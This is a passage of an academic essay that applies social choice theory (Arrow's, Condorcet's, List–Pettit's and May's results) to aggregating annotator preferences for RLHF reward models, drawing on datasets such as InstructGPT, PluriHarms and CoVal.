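The best rule in this case is a dictatorship. Conitzer and colleagues suggest a milder option, that developers might give more weight to more experienced evaluators, which would violate anonymity. Weak Pareto remains a sensible rule of thumb, because unanimity is usually good evidence, but annotators can all share the same misconception. Independence is no easier to justify than under extension, since an annotator's view of a third response may show how much she knows about the other two.

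Arrow was explicit that he was not writing about questions of this kind. He observed that if the social ranking of two alternatives stays the same however people's values change, there must be an objective social good that doesn't depend on what anyone wants. He associated that assumption with Plato and thought that it had become meaningless to modern minds. Whatever its merits in politics, it is common sense about medication doses, so Arrow's reasons for tying the social ranking to what individuals want don't apply to them. (Combining judgements about facts raises impossibility results of its own.)

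Labels can also be evidence of what a community believes or prefers, for example about whether a joke is offensive. The annotators should then resemble the community, or at least be good at predicting its reactions. Coyne recommends passing on the percentage who hold each view instead of a single verdict, because the developer is trying to learn how opinion is spread. Such a poll doesn't have to produce a social ordering. If majorities form a cycle over three responses, the three percentages are still an accurate report of public opinion. But a reward model gives each response one number, so the developer has to decide how much each group's view should count when turning the poll into rewards. The developer may then want some of Arrow's conditions for the sake of fairness.

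Coyne uses the dataset Anthropic described in 2022 as an example of the evidence role. Anthropic's researchers wrote that they did not aim to define "helpful" and "harmless", and mostly let crowdworkers interpret the words as they saw fit. They selected workers mainly for the sophistication and variety of their conversations with the model. They did not filter the workers by agreement on which responses were better, although they banned a few whose work was very poor. They hoped that diverse data and the "wisdom of the crowd" would give as good a return as a smaller, more carefully checked dataset.

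This reading is plausible but less certain than Coyne's reading of InstructGPT. Letting people decide for themselves what counts as harmful would also make sense in a poll, or for a group with the authority to decide. The best reason to prefer Coyne's interpretation is that the annotators were chosen for sophisticated conversation, so they are not a representative sample of the public.

### Annotators who have authority

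Coyne thinks it implausible that a lone annotator has any authority over how a model behaves. He argues that a group might acquire some if its members are a random or representative selection of the population and the developer consents to this. He compares such a group to a "mini-legislature". Legislators, like annotators, are paid and make decisions for other people, so neither fact shows that annotators can't be in a similar position.

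Arrow's conditions then regain most of their justification. No annotator has a better claim than the others, which supports non-dictatorship and the stronger requirement of anonymity. A developer that overruled a unanimous group would be taking back the authority it had granted, which supports weak Pareto. Because the developer may not choose annotators for their opinions, the rule must work for whatever disagreements arise.

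Coyne requires an annotator's verdict about harmfulness to be a reasonable view of harmfulness, which rules out some rankings. This requirement probably doesn't rule out enough to prevent majority cycles, since all three rankings in Mishra's profile could be reasonable.

The case for independence also becomes stronger, because without it a developer could steer the group it has agreed to obey by choosing which responses to show.

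Coyne suggests majority rule as a starting point for settling disagreements between annotators. He notes that people are often thought to have a reason to accept a result they voted against, particularly when they vote on many different issues and have other chances to be in the majority. Since majority rule can produce a cycle among three or more responses, a developer that takes the annotators' authority seriously still has to decide which of Arrow's conditions to give up.

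Coyne's clearest example of this role is jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues proposed in 2022. Their method models each annotator in a dataset separately and lets a practitioner choose which groups determine a classifier's verdict, and in what proportions. They argued that no classifier can make every user happy, so somebody has to choose. But because the practitioner picks the jury, the developer seems to keep more control than Coyne's account of authority would allow. Collective Constitutional AI comes closer to that account, because a representative outside body chooses the principles and an AI system applies them to individual responses.

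Coyne thinks different questions call for different roles. He recommends extension for a model's tone, evidence about facts for medication doses, evidence about community standards for offensiveness, and authority for politically controversial questions, such as whether a model should take a side or decline to. If he is right, Arrow's conditions could matter a lot for some of a developer's labels and hardly at all for others. The question about eating meat is probably one of the controversial ones, since reasonable people still disagree about it.

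### What developers actually ask annotators to do

Many instructions don't make the annotator's role clear. InstructGPT's annotators were told that their job was to ensure that outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless". Coyne points out that they had to guess whether to apply company policy, community standards or their own understanding of the words. He calls the likely result fragmentation, in which some annotators try to predict what the designers want and others give their own opinion. The percentage of annotators who prefer a response is then hard to interpret, because it mixes answers to different questions.

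Developers have also mixed the roles. Coyne notes that OpenAI aligned InstructGPT to its researchers' preferences, yet asked candidates how well they could identify speech that was sensitive for different groups, as though it wanted their independent knowledge. Anthropic let crowdworkers interpret harmlessness for themselves but discussed hard cases with them in a Slack channel. Coyne considers some combinations workable and compares them to a jury, whose verdict may deserve respect both because it tends to be correct and because the jurors were selected at random. But he argues that extension and authority can't be combined, because a developer that selects annotators for agreeing with it removes the independence that would give them authority.

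If a developer argues that Arrow's theorem is irrelevant because its annotators only apply company policy, it can't also claim that its model has democratic legitimacy because many people helped to train it. Coyne warns that developers who advertise one role for annotators but use them in another may appear to shift responsibility for a model's harms onto people who had little control over the outcome.

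Outsiders can rarely check which role annotators have now. In *Lecture 8* of his course on RLHF, Lambert says that a developer and its data vendor agree on detailed instructions for every task, and that people outside the laboratory normally never see them. OpenAI published the InstructGPT instructions and later deleted them, though Lambert recovered a copy. He considers NVIDIA's HelpSteer datasets the best examples of human preference data that a developer has released along with its methods. OpenAI publishes a Model Spec, which describes how its models should behave, but Lambert says outsiders can't verify whether the training data leads to that behaviour. One of the open questions he lists is whether annotators follow their instructions or their own values.

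Lambert's description of data contracts gives some support to the view that annotators extend the developer's judgement. A typical contract for human data costs about $500,000, and the developer discards much of the first batches while it narrows down its goals and methods. It would be odd to discard votes for that reason, but a developer might also discard early data because the work was careless.

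Some comparisons come from users rather than hired annotators. In one of Lambert's examples, ChatGPT shows a user two answers side by side. These users compare responses to their own requests, so the claim that annotators judge what other people will read does not apply to them.

### Whether annotators have rankings to report

Arrow's theorem and Mishra's application of it both take each person's ranking as given. Ghafouri and colleagues doubt that annotators always have such a ranking. They draw on research suggesting that people often don't hold complete preference orderings in advance, and instead form a view from whatever seems relevant when someone asks.

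Ghafouri and colleagues looked for signs of this in two datasets. In one of them, PRISM, people rated a model's responses, and some rated the same response to the same prompt more than once. One annotator gave a polite reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100, which the researchers attribute to the absence of any real attitude. Another rated a neutral response about whether Kanye is a good role model at 87 and later at 54. The researchers think this annotator may have had two defensible views, seeing the response as balanced on one occasion and as evasive on the other. They examined 44 cases in which the scores differed by at least 15 points, and attributed 25 to the lack of a real attitude and 14 to two defensible views. Because they selected only cases with differences this large, these numbers don't show how common such changes are.

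PluriHarms, in which 100 annotators rated the harmfulness of prompts from 0 to 100, gives a better idea of how often annotators rate the same request differently. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of prompts that they judged to be the same request in different words. An annotator's two ratings were within 15 points of each other in 70.8% of cases, but more than 30 points apart in 16.7%. One annotator gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version. The evidence is limited because there were only three pairs and a single researcher decided that the prompts in each were equivalent.

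Their widely applicable claim is that such instability changes the combined result. To test it, they measured how much each annotator's ratings varied among prompts on the same theme, such as self-harm, compared with random selections of that annotator's ratings. They then split the annotators at the median of this measure. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.19 points higher on average than the other half. This figure is the gap between the two halves, although the abstract describes it as the shift in mean ratings from filtering out inconsistent annotators. If both halves supplied similar numbers of ratings, removing the less consistent half would raise the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

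Ghafouri and colleagues found in a simulation that filtering annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of prompts. They repeatedly drew panels of five annotators for each prompt and took the majority view on whether its harm rating was above 50. Compared with panels drawn from everyone, panels from the more consistent half reversed the verdict on 17 prompts, and panels from the less consistent half reversed it on 11. Some reversals are expected for prompts rated close to 50, but the result still shows that a developer using small panels can get a different standard of harmfulness by changing which annotators it keeps.

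However, the measure of inconsistency may count careful distinctions as inconsistency. An annotator who distinguishes mild from severe prompts about self-harm will give them widely different ratings and may be counted as inconsistent, while one who rates every such prompt 100 will appear perfectly consistent. This could explain part of the link between consistency and higher harm ratings. The repeated greeting and the reworded requests are more direct evidence that some annotators lack stable views.

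Unstable ratings don't obviously violate Arrow's requirement of transitivity, because an annotator who gives each response a number still ranks the responses in a coherent order. But the same annotator might have ranked them differently the next day, so the profile depends partly on when and how the developer asked. Ghafouri and colleagues accept that a developer can reasonably treat choosing one response over another in 75% of contexts as a weak preference. If an annotator has no view at all, a voting rule has no preference from that annotator to combine with the others.

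The form of the question can also make annotators report a preference they don't have. Arrow's rankings allow ties, but Lambert notes that the eight-point scale Anthropic used for early versions of Claude did not, so annotators had to favour one response even if they thought both were equally good. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) raises the related problem of what a combined label measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable. A 55 to 45 split among a hundred annotators might reflect real disagreement, or all of them might have been happy with either response.

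Other annotators have stable rankings but rank outputs by different criteria. Ghafouri and colleagues give the example of "helpful", which one annotator may take to mean informative, another emotionally supportive and another actionable. Each may answer consistently, so repeating questions won't reveal the problem. Clearer instructions can fix this if the developer has a particular meaning in mind, but if it wants to know what the public means by the word, they would remove the disagreement it is trying to measure.

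These findings weaken Mishra's assumption that every annotator has a ranking of all the alternatives, but they also give little support to the view that annotators are judges. If an annotator's rating of a dangerous request falls from 100 to 0 when the wording changes, the annotator is applying the developer's standard badly, and the ratings are poor evidence of anything else. Adding annotators will not cancel out such errors if the errors tend to be in the same direction.

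Removing unstable annotators is easiest to defend under extension, where the developer may choose whomever it likes. It is harder to defend if the annotators are supposed to represent the public, because the public includes people with unsettled opinions. Conitzer and colleagues worry that a developer allowed to correct people's feedback could use that power to remove whatever it finds inconvenient. Ghafouri and colleagues found that age, income, politics and other traits barely predicted who would be inconsistent, so filtering might not exclude any particular demographic group. In PluriHarms, however, filtering would favour people with a stricter view of harm.

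## Whether combining judgements escapes the impossibility results

Suppose that annotators are judges, and that one response is more accurate than another whatever anybody thinks. An annotator who ranks a false answer above a true one has then made a mistake, unlike a voter who prefers low taxes. The developer wants a method that usually finds the correct ranking. Arrow's conditions don't include finding the correct ranking, so a method could violate one of them and still be the best available. Condorcet, who discovered the majority cycle, also thought about voting in this way.

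### Majorities and matters of fact

Condorcet's jury theorem applies to questions with two possible answers, one of them correct. It assumes that each member of a group has the same chance of being right, above one half, and is right or wrong independently of the others. Under these assumptions, the majority's chance of being right rises with the size of the group and approaches certainty, if we count only odd-sized groups, which can't tie.

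Suppose each annotator is right 60% of the time. With three annotators, all three are right 21.6% of the time and exactly two are right 43.2% of the time, so the majority is right 64.8% of the time. The figure is about 68% for five annotators and 98% for 101.

The margin of victory shows how far to trust a particular result. Young (1994), in *Optimal Group Decisions*, considers 100 voters who are each right 60% of the time and who split 55 to 45. That split is about 58 times more probable if the majority is right than if it is wrong, because each vote of the margin multiplies the odds by 1.5 (0.6/0.4), and 1.5^10 is about 58. If the two answers were equally likely to be correct beforehand, the majority's answer is now about 98% likely to be correct. When five such annotators split 3 to 2, the majority's answer is only 60% likely to be correct. Coyne suggests that, for objective facts, Condorcet's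 reasoning may justify reducing the labels to a single yes or no, but that would treat the 55 to 45 and 3 to 2 results as equally reliable.

Equal votes are best only when the annotators are equally competent. If they aren't, the most accurate rule weights each vote by log(p / (1 − p)), where p is that person's chance of being right. Someone who is right 90% of the time then gets about 5.4 times the weight of someone who is right 60% of the time. This is why the pharmacist in the earlier example should overrule four less reliable colleagues. But Young describes a committee with two members who are right 90% of the time and three who are right 60% of the time. The two experts prevail when they agree, and the other three decide by majority when the experts disagree. This rule is right about 93% of the time, compared with 90% for either expert alone. Whether the most accurate rule is a dictatorship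 therefore depends on how competent each member of the group is.

The assumption of independence is hard to defend. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* points out that people who never communicate can still make the same mistakes, because they share evidence, concepts and circumstances. A developer's annotators all read the same instructions and the same responses. Suppose each annotator is right 70% of the time on four-fifths of the prompts, but only 30% of the time on the rest, where a false response is unusually well written. Each is then right 62% of the time overall. If their errors were independent, the majority of a large group would almost never be wrong. But because they tend to err on the same prompts, the majority will nearly always be right on the ordinary prompts and wrong on the others, so its accuracy approaches but never exceeds 80% as annotators are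 added.

Competence and independence are also hard to satisfy together. In this example, the annotators' errors are independent once the type of prompt is fixed, but their competence is below one half for one type. If the types are combined, the annotators are competent overall but their errors are correlated. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy argues that the two assumptions are almost never justified together, and sets out a revised theorem that requires people to be competent more often than not. Under this theorem, larger groups are still more accurate than smaller ones, but even the largest can be wrong.

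There must also be a correct answer. Some philosophers doubt that moral and political questions have one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that the more common problem in politics is that the question is ambiguous. Voters in a presidential election may be judging who would best promote the public good or who would best satisfy the citizens' preferences, and the correct answers to those questions can differ. Annotators who are asked only which response is better face the same ambiguity.

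### The ranking most likely to be true

The jury theorem covers only two alternatives, and Arrow's conditions don't conflict when there are only two. Suppose the 100 annotators in Mishra's profile are ranking three answers to a medical question, a, b and c, by accuracy. Majorities still favour a over b by 55 to 45, b over c by 75 to 25, and c over a by 70 to 30. A true ranking can't contain a cycle, so at least one of these majorities must be wrong.

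Condorcet's solution, as Young reconstructs it, is to ask how probable the votes would be if each possible ranking were the true one, and to choose the ranking that makes them most probable. The calculation assumes that every annotator has the same chance p, above one half, of ordering any given pair correctly, and that all these pairwise judgements are independent. If s is the number of pairwise votes that agree with a ranking and M is the total number of pairwise votes, the probability of the votes is proportional to

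p^s × (1 − p)^(M − s)

Because p is larger than 1 − p, the best ranking is the one with the highest s. There are six rankings to compare:

| Possible true ranking | Pairwise votes that agree with it | Total |
|---|---|---|
| b, c, a | 75 + 70 + 45 | 190 |
| a, b, c | 55 + 75 + 30 | 160 |
| b, a, c | 45 + 30 + 75 | 150 |
| c, a, b | 70 + 55 + 25 | 150 |
| c, b, a | 25 + 45 + 70 | 140 |
| a, c, b | 30 + 25 + 55 | 110 |

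The most likely ranking is b, c, a, which puts b above a even though 55 of the 100 annotators think a is more accurate. Any ranking that puts a above b has to contradict either the 75 annotators who put b above c or the 70 who put c above a, and both of those majorities are stronger evidence than the 55 votes for a over b. If p is 60%, the votes are 1.5 to the power of 30, or roughly 190,000, times more probable under b, c, a than under a, b, c. That number shouldn't be taken literally, because annotators' errors are unlikely to be fully independent.

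Like ranked pairs, which gives the same ranking here, this method violates independence of irrelevant alternatives. If the 45 annotators who rank the answers b, c, a moved c to last place, the most likely ranking would become a, b, c. If annotators express preferences, one may reasonably ask why their views about c should affect the order of a and b. But if they estimate accuracy, a vote that b beats c and a vote that c beats a are both indirect evidence that b beats a, and a rule that satisfied independence would have to ignore this evidence.

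Condorcet used an early version of the independence condition to attack the Borda count. In his example, Peter beats Paul by 41 votes to 40 and Jack by 60 to 21, but Paul wins the Borda count because he beats Jack by a wider margin. Condorcet complained that the method relied on "irrelevant factors" when it compared Peter with Paul. Young observes that every reasonable rule is open to some version of this complaint, including Condorcet's own when majorities form a cycle.

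Condorcet's rule does satisfy a weaker condition, which Young calls local independence of irrelevant alternatives. If some alternatives are next to each other in the collective ranking, their order must stay the same when the others are removed. In the medical example, removing a leaves b above c, and removing b leaves c above a. Removing c puts a above b, but the condition allows this because c was between them. This condition could be useful to a developer because adding plainly inferior responses that finish at the bottom, whether by accident or to steer the result, will not change the order of the responses at the top.

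Young reports that only Condorcet's rule satisfies local independence and four other conditions. The other four require a rule to treat voters alike, treat alternatives alike, respect unanimous preferences, and, if two groups separately reach the same ranking, keep that ranking when their votes are pooled. Condorcet's rule can also be justified without reference to truth. In 1959, John Kemeny proposed measuring the distance between two rankings by the number of pairs they order differently. Condorcet's rule selects the ranking with the smallest total distance from everybody's own, so it can be seen as a compromise between people with different values. A developer unsure whether its labels are judgements or preferences might therefore use the same rule in either case.

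The argument for this rule depends on how annotators make mistakes. Young assumes that an annotator is as likely to misjudge an obvious comparison as a close one. The Bradley-Terry model, which developers normally use, assumes instead that errors become rarer as the gap in reward grows. Fitting that model also finds the likeliest explanation of the labels, but it may produce a different ranking because it assumes a different pattern of error. The choice of rule also depends on whether the developer wants a complete ranking or only the best alternative. In the earlier article *Condorcet's Theory of Voting* (1988), Young notes that Condorcet's rule finds the likeliest complete ranking, but the Borda count sometimes gives a better estimate of which single alternative is best. So treating labels as judgements gives the developer a good reason to abandon full independence, but does not by itself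 determine which rule to use instead.

### Judgements that have to fit together

Developers can also ask annotators for separate answers to several connected questions. Suppose a response advises someone to take "a handful" of a certain tablet. The developer's policy is that a response of this kind is harmful if and only if it names a dose and the dose is unsafe. Three annotators accept the policy but disagree about how it applies:

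| | Names a dose | The dose is unsafe | Harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotator 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotator 2 | Yes | No | No |
| Annotator 3 | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Annotator 2 thinks a handful of these tablets would be harmless. Annotator 3 thinks it would be harmful, but finds "a handful" too vague to count as a dose. Each annotator's answers are consistent, yet majorities hold that the response names a dose, that the dose is unsafe, and that the response isn't harmful. Together, these majority views contradict the policy that every annotator accepts.

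Christian List and Philip Pettit showed in 2002 that the trouble isn't peculiar to majority voting. They considered rules that turn people's yes-or-no judgements on connected propositions into collective ones, where the propositions include at least two basic claims and their conjunction. They proved that no rule for two or more people can meet all of these requirements:

- It works for every combination of complete and consistent individual judgements.
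- Its collective judgements are always complete and consistent.
- It treats everybody alike.
- The collective judgement on each proposition depends only on people's judgements on that proposition, and depends on them in the same way for every proposition. List and Pettit called this systematicity.

The table contains almost the whole proof for three annotators. Two of them accept that the response names a dose, two accept that the dose is unsafe, and two accept that the response is not harmful. Because the rule treats all annotators alike and all propositions alike, it must accept all three propositions or reject all three. Accepting them all is inconsistent, and so is rejecting them all, because that means concluding that the response names no dose, that the dose is safe, and that the response is harmful.

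Conitzer and colleagues cite this result as an example of naive aggregation going wrong, and it applies to judgements, which are what List and Pettit wrote about. But systematicity is hard to justify when the aim is accuracy, for much the same reason as Arrow's independence condition. Annotators' answers about the dose are evidence about whether the response is harmful, and systematicity prevents the rule from using that evidence.

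Without that restriction, the developer could take the majority view on each of the two premises and apply its policy to them, which would classify the response as harmful. Or it could take the majority view on the conclusion alone, which would classify the response as harmless. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the more accurate procedure is, roughly, the one that relies on the questions people are good at answering. Suppose three annotators are each right 80% of the time on each premise, with independent errors, and draw the conclusion that the policy implies. If a response names an unsafe dose, voting on the premises identifies it as harmful about 80% of the time, compared with about 70% for voting on the conclusion. If a response names a safe dose, voting on the conclusion is slightly more accurate, at 93% against 91%. A developer that is more worried about missing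 dangerous responses than about false alarms should probably ask about the premises. A developer that has to explain its decisions has another reason to do so, because the premises provide grounds for the verdict.

Some rules satisfy a weaker condition than systematicity, under which the combined judgement on each proposition depends only on the annotators' judgements of that proposition, but the threshold can differ between propositions. For instance, the developer could accept that a response names a dose, that the dose is unsafe or that the response is harmful only if all the annotators say so. This rule is always consistent and treats annotators alike. But it would be a poor safety rule, because a single annotator could stop the developer from flagging a dangerous response. The opposite rule, which accepts a claim if any annotator does, can be inconsistent. If annotators 2 and 3 were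 the only ones, it would accept both premises and reject the conclusion.

A better solution is to stop requiring collective judgements to be yes or no. The shares of annotators who said yes are 67%, 67% and 33%. These are consistent as probabilities, and someone who thought each annotator's whole set of answers equally likely to be correct could reasonably hold them. Averaging answers this way always gives consistent probabilities when each annotator's answers are consistent. It also treats annotators alike, and the probability for each proposition depends only on the answers about that proposition. The developer could then treat a response as harmful whenever the probability exceeded, say, 20%, because releasing a dangerous answer is worse than withholding a safe one. This counts against Coyne's suggestion that a single yes or no may be enough for objective facts.

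### Arrow's theorem as a theorem about judgements

Franz Dietrich and List showed in 2007 that Arrow's theorem can be derived from a result about combining judgements. They treat a ranking as a set of judgements on propositions of the form "x is better than y". An annotator who ranks the medical answers b, c, a accepts that b is better than c, that c is better than a, and that b is better than a. The rules of a strict ranking connect these propositions, much as the developer's policy connects the propositions about doses, so anyone who accepts the first two has to accept the third.

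Mishra's majority cycle is then another case of inconsistent majority judgements, because no ranking makes all three of the propositions that majorities accept true.

Dietrich and List's theorem applies to sets of propositions in which a chain of implications links each proposition to every other. Each step in the chain may rely on other propositions in the set. (The set must also meet a technical condition about which contradictions it contains.) For any such set, only a dictatorship can do all of the following: work for every combination of consistent judgements, always produce complete and consistent collective judgements, accept any proposition that everyone accepts, and judge each proposition solely on people's judgements of that proposition. Propositions that compare three or more alternatives form such a set. For these propositions, accepting whatever everyone accepts becomes Arrow's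 Pareto condition, and judging each proposition separately becomes independence of irrelevant alternatives, which gives Arrow's theorem for rankings without ties.

The propositions about doses are less tightly connected, so a rule that requires unanimity before accepting any of them can be consistent without a dictator. An equivalent rule for rankings would require unanimity to accept either "a is better than b" or "b is better than a". Whenever the annotators disagreed about the pair, the rule would accept neither, leaving the ranking incomplete.

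Dietrich and List's derivation is the clearest reason to doubt that the difference between preferences and judgements matters mathematically. If a label means "this response is more accurate", their theorem covers that proposition. A critic can still object to judging each proposition separately, but would be rejecting one of the theorem's conditions, not showing that the theorem is about something else.

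### Rankings without voters

Other writers have applied Arrow's theorem to rankings that don't come from people. The historian of science Thomas Kuhn held that scientists judge theories by several criteria, including accuracy, simplicity and scope, and that no single algorithm tells them how to combine these. Samir Okasha argued in 2011 that, by Arrow's theorem, no acceptable algorithm exists if each criterion only ranks the theories and Arrow's conditions are reasonable for criteria, whereas Kuhn had thought there were many. Okasha suggested avoiding this result by giving the algorithm more information than rankings. Statisticians, for example, often score a model on how well it fits the data and on how simple it is, then trade one score off against the other.

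Michael Morreau replied that unrestricted domain makes little sense in theory choice. A voter could have ranked the candidates differently, but the ranking of two given theories by simplicity could hardly have been different. A method for choosing between those theories therefore doesn't have to work for every combination of rankings. He accepted that some versions of Arrow's theorem require only a sufficiently varied set of combinations, so they may still limit theory choice to some extent.

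This reply might help a developer that scores responses by fixed properties, such as length or the number of sources cited, but it helps less if the developer relies on annotators. Even if the true ranking of three answers by accuracy couldn't have been different, annotators make mistakes, and a group of them might report any combination of rankings. Arrow's condition of unrestricted domain therefore still seems largely justified for judgements, unless the developer knows enough about its annotators to rule out some patterns of error.

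Jacob Stegenga proved a similar theorem in 2013 about different kinds of evidence, such as clinical trials, animal experiments and observational studies, which may rank rival hypotheses differently. His examples show that Arrow's conditions needn't be about fairness. A scientist who always let clinical trials override animal experiments would be using a dictatorial rule in Arrow's sense. The rule might be a bad one because it wastes information, but it wouldn't be unfair to the animal experiments.

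The closest of these results to the training of AI systems is Muandet (2022), in *Impossibility of Collective Intelligence*. Muandet's "voters" are separate sources of training data, which might be hospitals, mobile phones or demographic groups, and the alternatives are the models that a learning algorithm could select. For each source, a number called the risk shows how badly each model performs on its data. Muandet assumes that an algorithm must choose consistently from different menus of models and imposes four conditions on it:

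- If one model has lower risk than another in every source, the algorithm chooses it over the other.
- The choice from a menu depends only on how the models on that menu compare in each source.
- The choice stays the same if each source's risks are multiplied by a positive number and shifted by a constant, even when these numbers differ between sources.
- No single source always determines the choice between two models.

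With three or more sources, no algorithm meets all four conditions. Dropping the last condition leaves only algorithms that pick one source and minimise the risk on it, ignoring the rest.

Muandet's third condition is strong enough to rule out averaging error rates across sources. Suppose one diagnostic model makes errors on 2%, 20% and 5% of patients at three hospitals, and another makes errors on 4%, 10% and 5%. Their average error rates are 9% and about 6.3%, so the second model looks better. If the first hospital instead reports errors per thousand patients while the others still report them per hundred, the averages of the reported numbers become 15 and about 18.3, which favours the first model. The condition requires the same choice in both cases, so averaging violates it. This restriction would be sensible if nobody knew which units the hospitals used, but the hospitals could report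 their units. As Muandet states the conditions, the second already implies the third, because it allows the algorithm to use only each source's ranking of the models. Muandet concludes that the lack of meaningful comparisons between sources is one of the main obstacles to designing algorithms that learn from several of them.

Annotators could provide comparable information by grading responses on a common scale instead of ranking them. If the developer takes the median of each response's grades, the order of two responses depends only on their own grades, and cycles can't occur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a jury theorem for grades that Morreau proved in 2021. It assumes that graders judge independently and all have the same chances of giving each grade. The median is almost certain to be correct in a large enough group if the graders' chance of being exactly right is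 greater than the difference between their chances of grading too high and too low. Graders who are right 40% of the time, too high 35% of the time and too low 25% of the time would meet this condition. But graders must all mean the same thing by a grade, and the unstable ratings that Ghafouri and colleagues found suggest that developers can't assume this.

### Where the correct answer comes from

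Arrow's theorem, List and Pettit's theorem, and Dietrich and List's theorem all hold for judgements. But collecting judgements gives a developer better reasons to give up independence, systematicity and the equal treatment of annotators. The developer still needs consistency if it wants a ranking or a set of yes-or-no verdicts.

These reasons apply only if a correct answer exists before anyone votes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that jury theorems in general require this, but that people can construct the standard of correctness themselves, provided they do so before the decision. A developer's written policy could be such a standard. If annotators are only applying that policy, even the responses about eating meat may have a correct ranking, the one the policy implies. A vote about the No response can then be evidence about how the policy ranks the other two.

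When annotators have the authority to decide how the model should answer, however, their votes are supposed to set the standard, so no correct answer exists before they vote. If 55% of them prefer the Yes response to the balanced one, the developer can't use their colleagues' votes about the No response as evidence that they are mistaken. It would have to defend putting the balanced response first as a fair compromise.

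## Comparing two responses at a time, and why Arrow needs three alternatives

If 55% of annotators prefer the Yes response about eating meat to the balanced one, and these are the only possible responses, a developer can follow the majority. Arrow's conditions conflict only when there are three or more alternatives. Annotators usually compare two responses at a time, so it may seem that his theorem never applies to their judgments.

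Xiao, Shi and colleagues (2025) asked in *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* why RLHF works well in practice despite violating many conditions from social choice theory. They considered a similar idea, that majorities can't form a cycle if a developer compares only two responses to each prompt. They accepted that this setup describes some public datasets, but not the data behind the most advanced models, since OpenAI asked InstructGPT's annotators to rank between four and nine responses to a prompt.

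### Majority rule with two alternatives

Kenneth May's theorem of 1952 explains why two alternatives cause so little trouble. Each person votes for x, votes for y or abstains. For every combination of votes, a rule declares x the winner, y the winner or a tie. May proved that majority rule is the only rule that meets three conditions:

- Anonymity: the result stays the same if two people swap votes.
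- Neutrality: if everybody who voted for x votes for y instead, and the reverse, then the result also reverses. A tie remains a tie.
- Positive responsiveness: if x is winning or tied, and one person changes her vote in favour of x while nobody else changes, then x wins outright.

The proof starts from anonymity, which means that only the number of votes on each side matters. Suppose the numbers are equal. If everybody switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must stay the same. But neutrality requires the result to reverse, and only a tie satisfies both requirements. Now suppose that 55 annotators vote for the Yes response and 45 for the balanced one. If ten of the 55 had abstained, the vote would have been tied at 45 each. If those ten then vote for Yes one at a time, positive responsiveness makes Yes the winner after the first vote and keeps it ahead after the other nine.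 The same argument works for any margin.

Every other rule therefore violates at least one condition. Keeping the current response unless two thirds of annotators prefer the new one violates neutrality. Counting experts' votes twice violates anonymity, and declaring a tie whenever the margin is below ten votes violates positive responsiveness.

A third alternative undermines this result. Arrow's independence condition makes each pair a separate contest. If May's conditions apply to every contest, majority rule has to decide them all. This produces a cycle in Mishra's profile, where 30% of annotators rank the responses Yes, balanced, No; 45% rank them balanced, No, Yes; and 25% rank them No, Yes, balanced.

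Without independence, many rules meet natural extensions of May's conditions, and they can produce different winners. In the earlier example with 23 voters, c won when first place was worth 2 points, second place 1 and third place 0. If first place is worth 3 points instead, b wins with 33 points, against 31 for c and 28 for a. Both scoring systems treat voters alike, treat alternatives alike, and break a tie for first place in favour of an alternative that one voter moves up, so the extended conditions can't settle which system to use.

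### One reward for every response

Whether Arrow's theorem applies depends on how many responses the final result has to rank, not on how many an annotator sees at once. Condorcet's cycle, for example, consists of three majority votes, each between two alternatives. A reward model gives every response a number, so its ranking is always transitive.

*Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* (Liu, Long and colleagues, 2025) gives the exact condition under which this causes a conflict. Suppose a developer wants the majority's preferred response in every pair to have the higher reward. If no pair is tied, suitable rewards exist if and only if the majority preferences contain no cycle. Without a cycle, the developer can order the responses so that each one beats all those after it, then assign any descending series of numbers as rewards. This result holds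 for any kind of reward model, including ones that don't use the Bradley-Terry formula.

Liu and colleagues also show that a developer looking for cycles needs to check only groups of three responses. Suppose w beats x, x beats y, y beats z and z beats w. If y beats w, then w, x and y form a cycle of three. If w beats y, then w, y and z form one. Longer cycles can be reduced to three responses in the same way.

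When majorities form a cycle, training still produces rewards, but they contradict at least one majority. Whether a cycle can form for a particular prompt depends on which responses are possible.

Some systems have only two alternatives, such as a content filter that can answer only "allow" or "block". May's theorem applies to such a filter, and Arrow's theorem is no obstacle.

If a developer samples several responses and asks annotators to compare them in pairs, the preferences can form a cycle. Xiao and colleagues give the smallest example, a dataset of three labels in which the first response is preferred to the second, the second to the third, and the third to the first. The labels may come from one annotator or from several. Fitting a reward model to them gives all three responses the same reward.

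In most cases, though, a language model can write responses that no annotator has seen, and the reward model has to score these too. Dai and Fleisig compare this to measuring the merits of candidates who haven't yet entered an election. Even if annotators saw only two responses to a prompt, the reward model implicitly ranks every response the language model could give.

Majority preferences can then conflict across prompts, even if each prompt has only two responses. For example, a dataset might pair responses written in a blunt, balanced or cautious style. Most annotators might prefer blunt to balanced on a question about diet, balanced to cautious on a question about debt, and cautious to blunt on a question about a rash. If the reward model scores only style, no scores for the three styles can agree with all three majorities. A more flexible reward model could learn a different order of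 styles for each prompt and fit every label, but it would still have to rank all three styles on a fourth prompt that has no labels.

Nobody has ranked the unseen responses, so Arrow's framework doesn't fit this case exactly. But annotators might well have preferences about those responses if someone asked. If the majority preferences formed a cycle, no reward model could match all of them, however well it generalised.

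### How many responses and annotators each prompt has

Some datasets consist of paired comparisons. *ResponseRank* (2025) gives figures for one, MultiPref, and *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (2025) describes another, with responses from NVIDIA's Nemotron models. Two newer projects instead asked many people about the same four responses. In *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2025) released Community Alignment, which contains 233,319 comparisons from five countries. For *CoVal*, a study at OpenAI, Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) recruited about 1,000 people from 19 countries.

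| Dataset | Responses | Annotators |
|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT | 4 to 9 per prompt, ranked | 1 per comparison, on Xiao and colleagues' assumption |
| MultiPref | 2 per comparison, with about 2 comparisons per prompt | 4 per comparison |
| Nemotron responses | 2 per prompt | 3 to 5 per prompt |
| Community Alignment | 4 per prompt, of which the annotator picks one | At least 10 for 2,582 prompts |
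| CoVal | 4 per prompt, ranked | About 17 per prompt |

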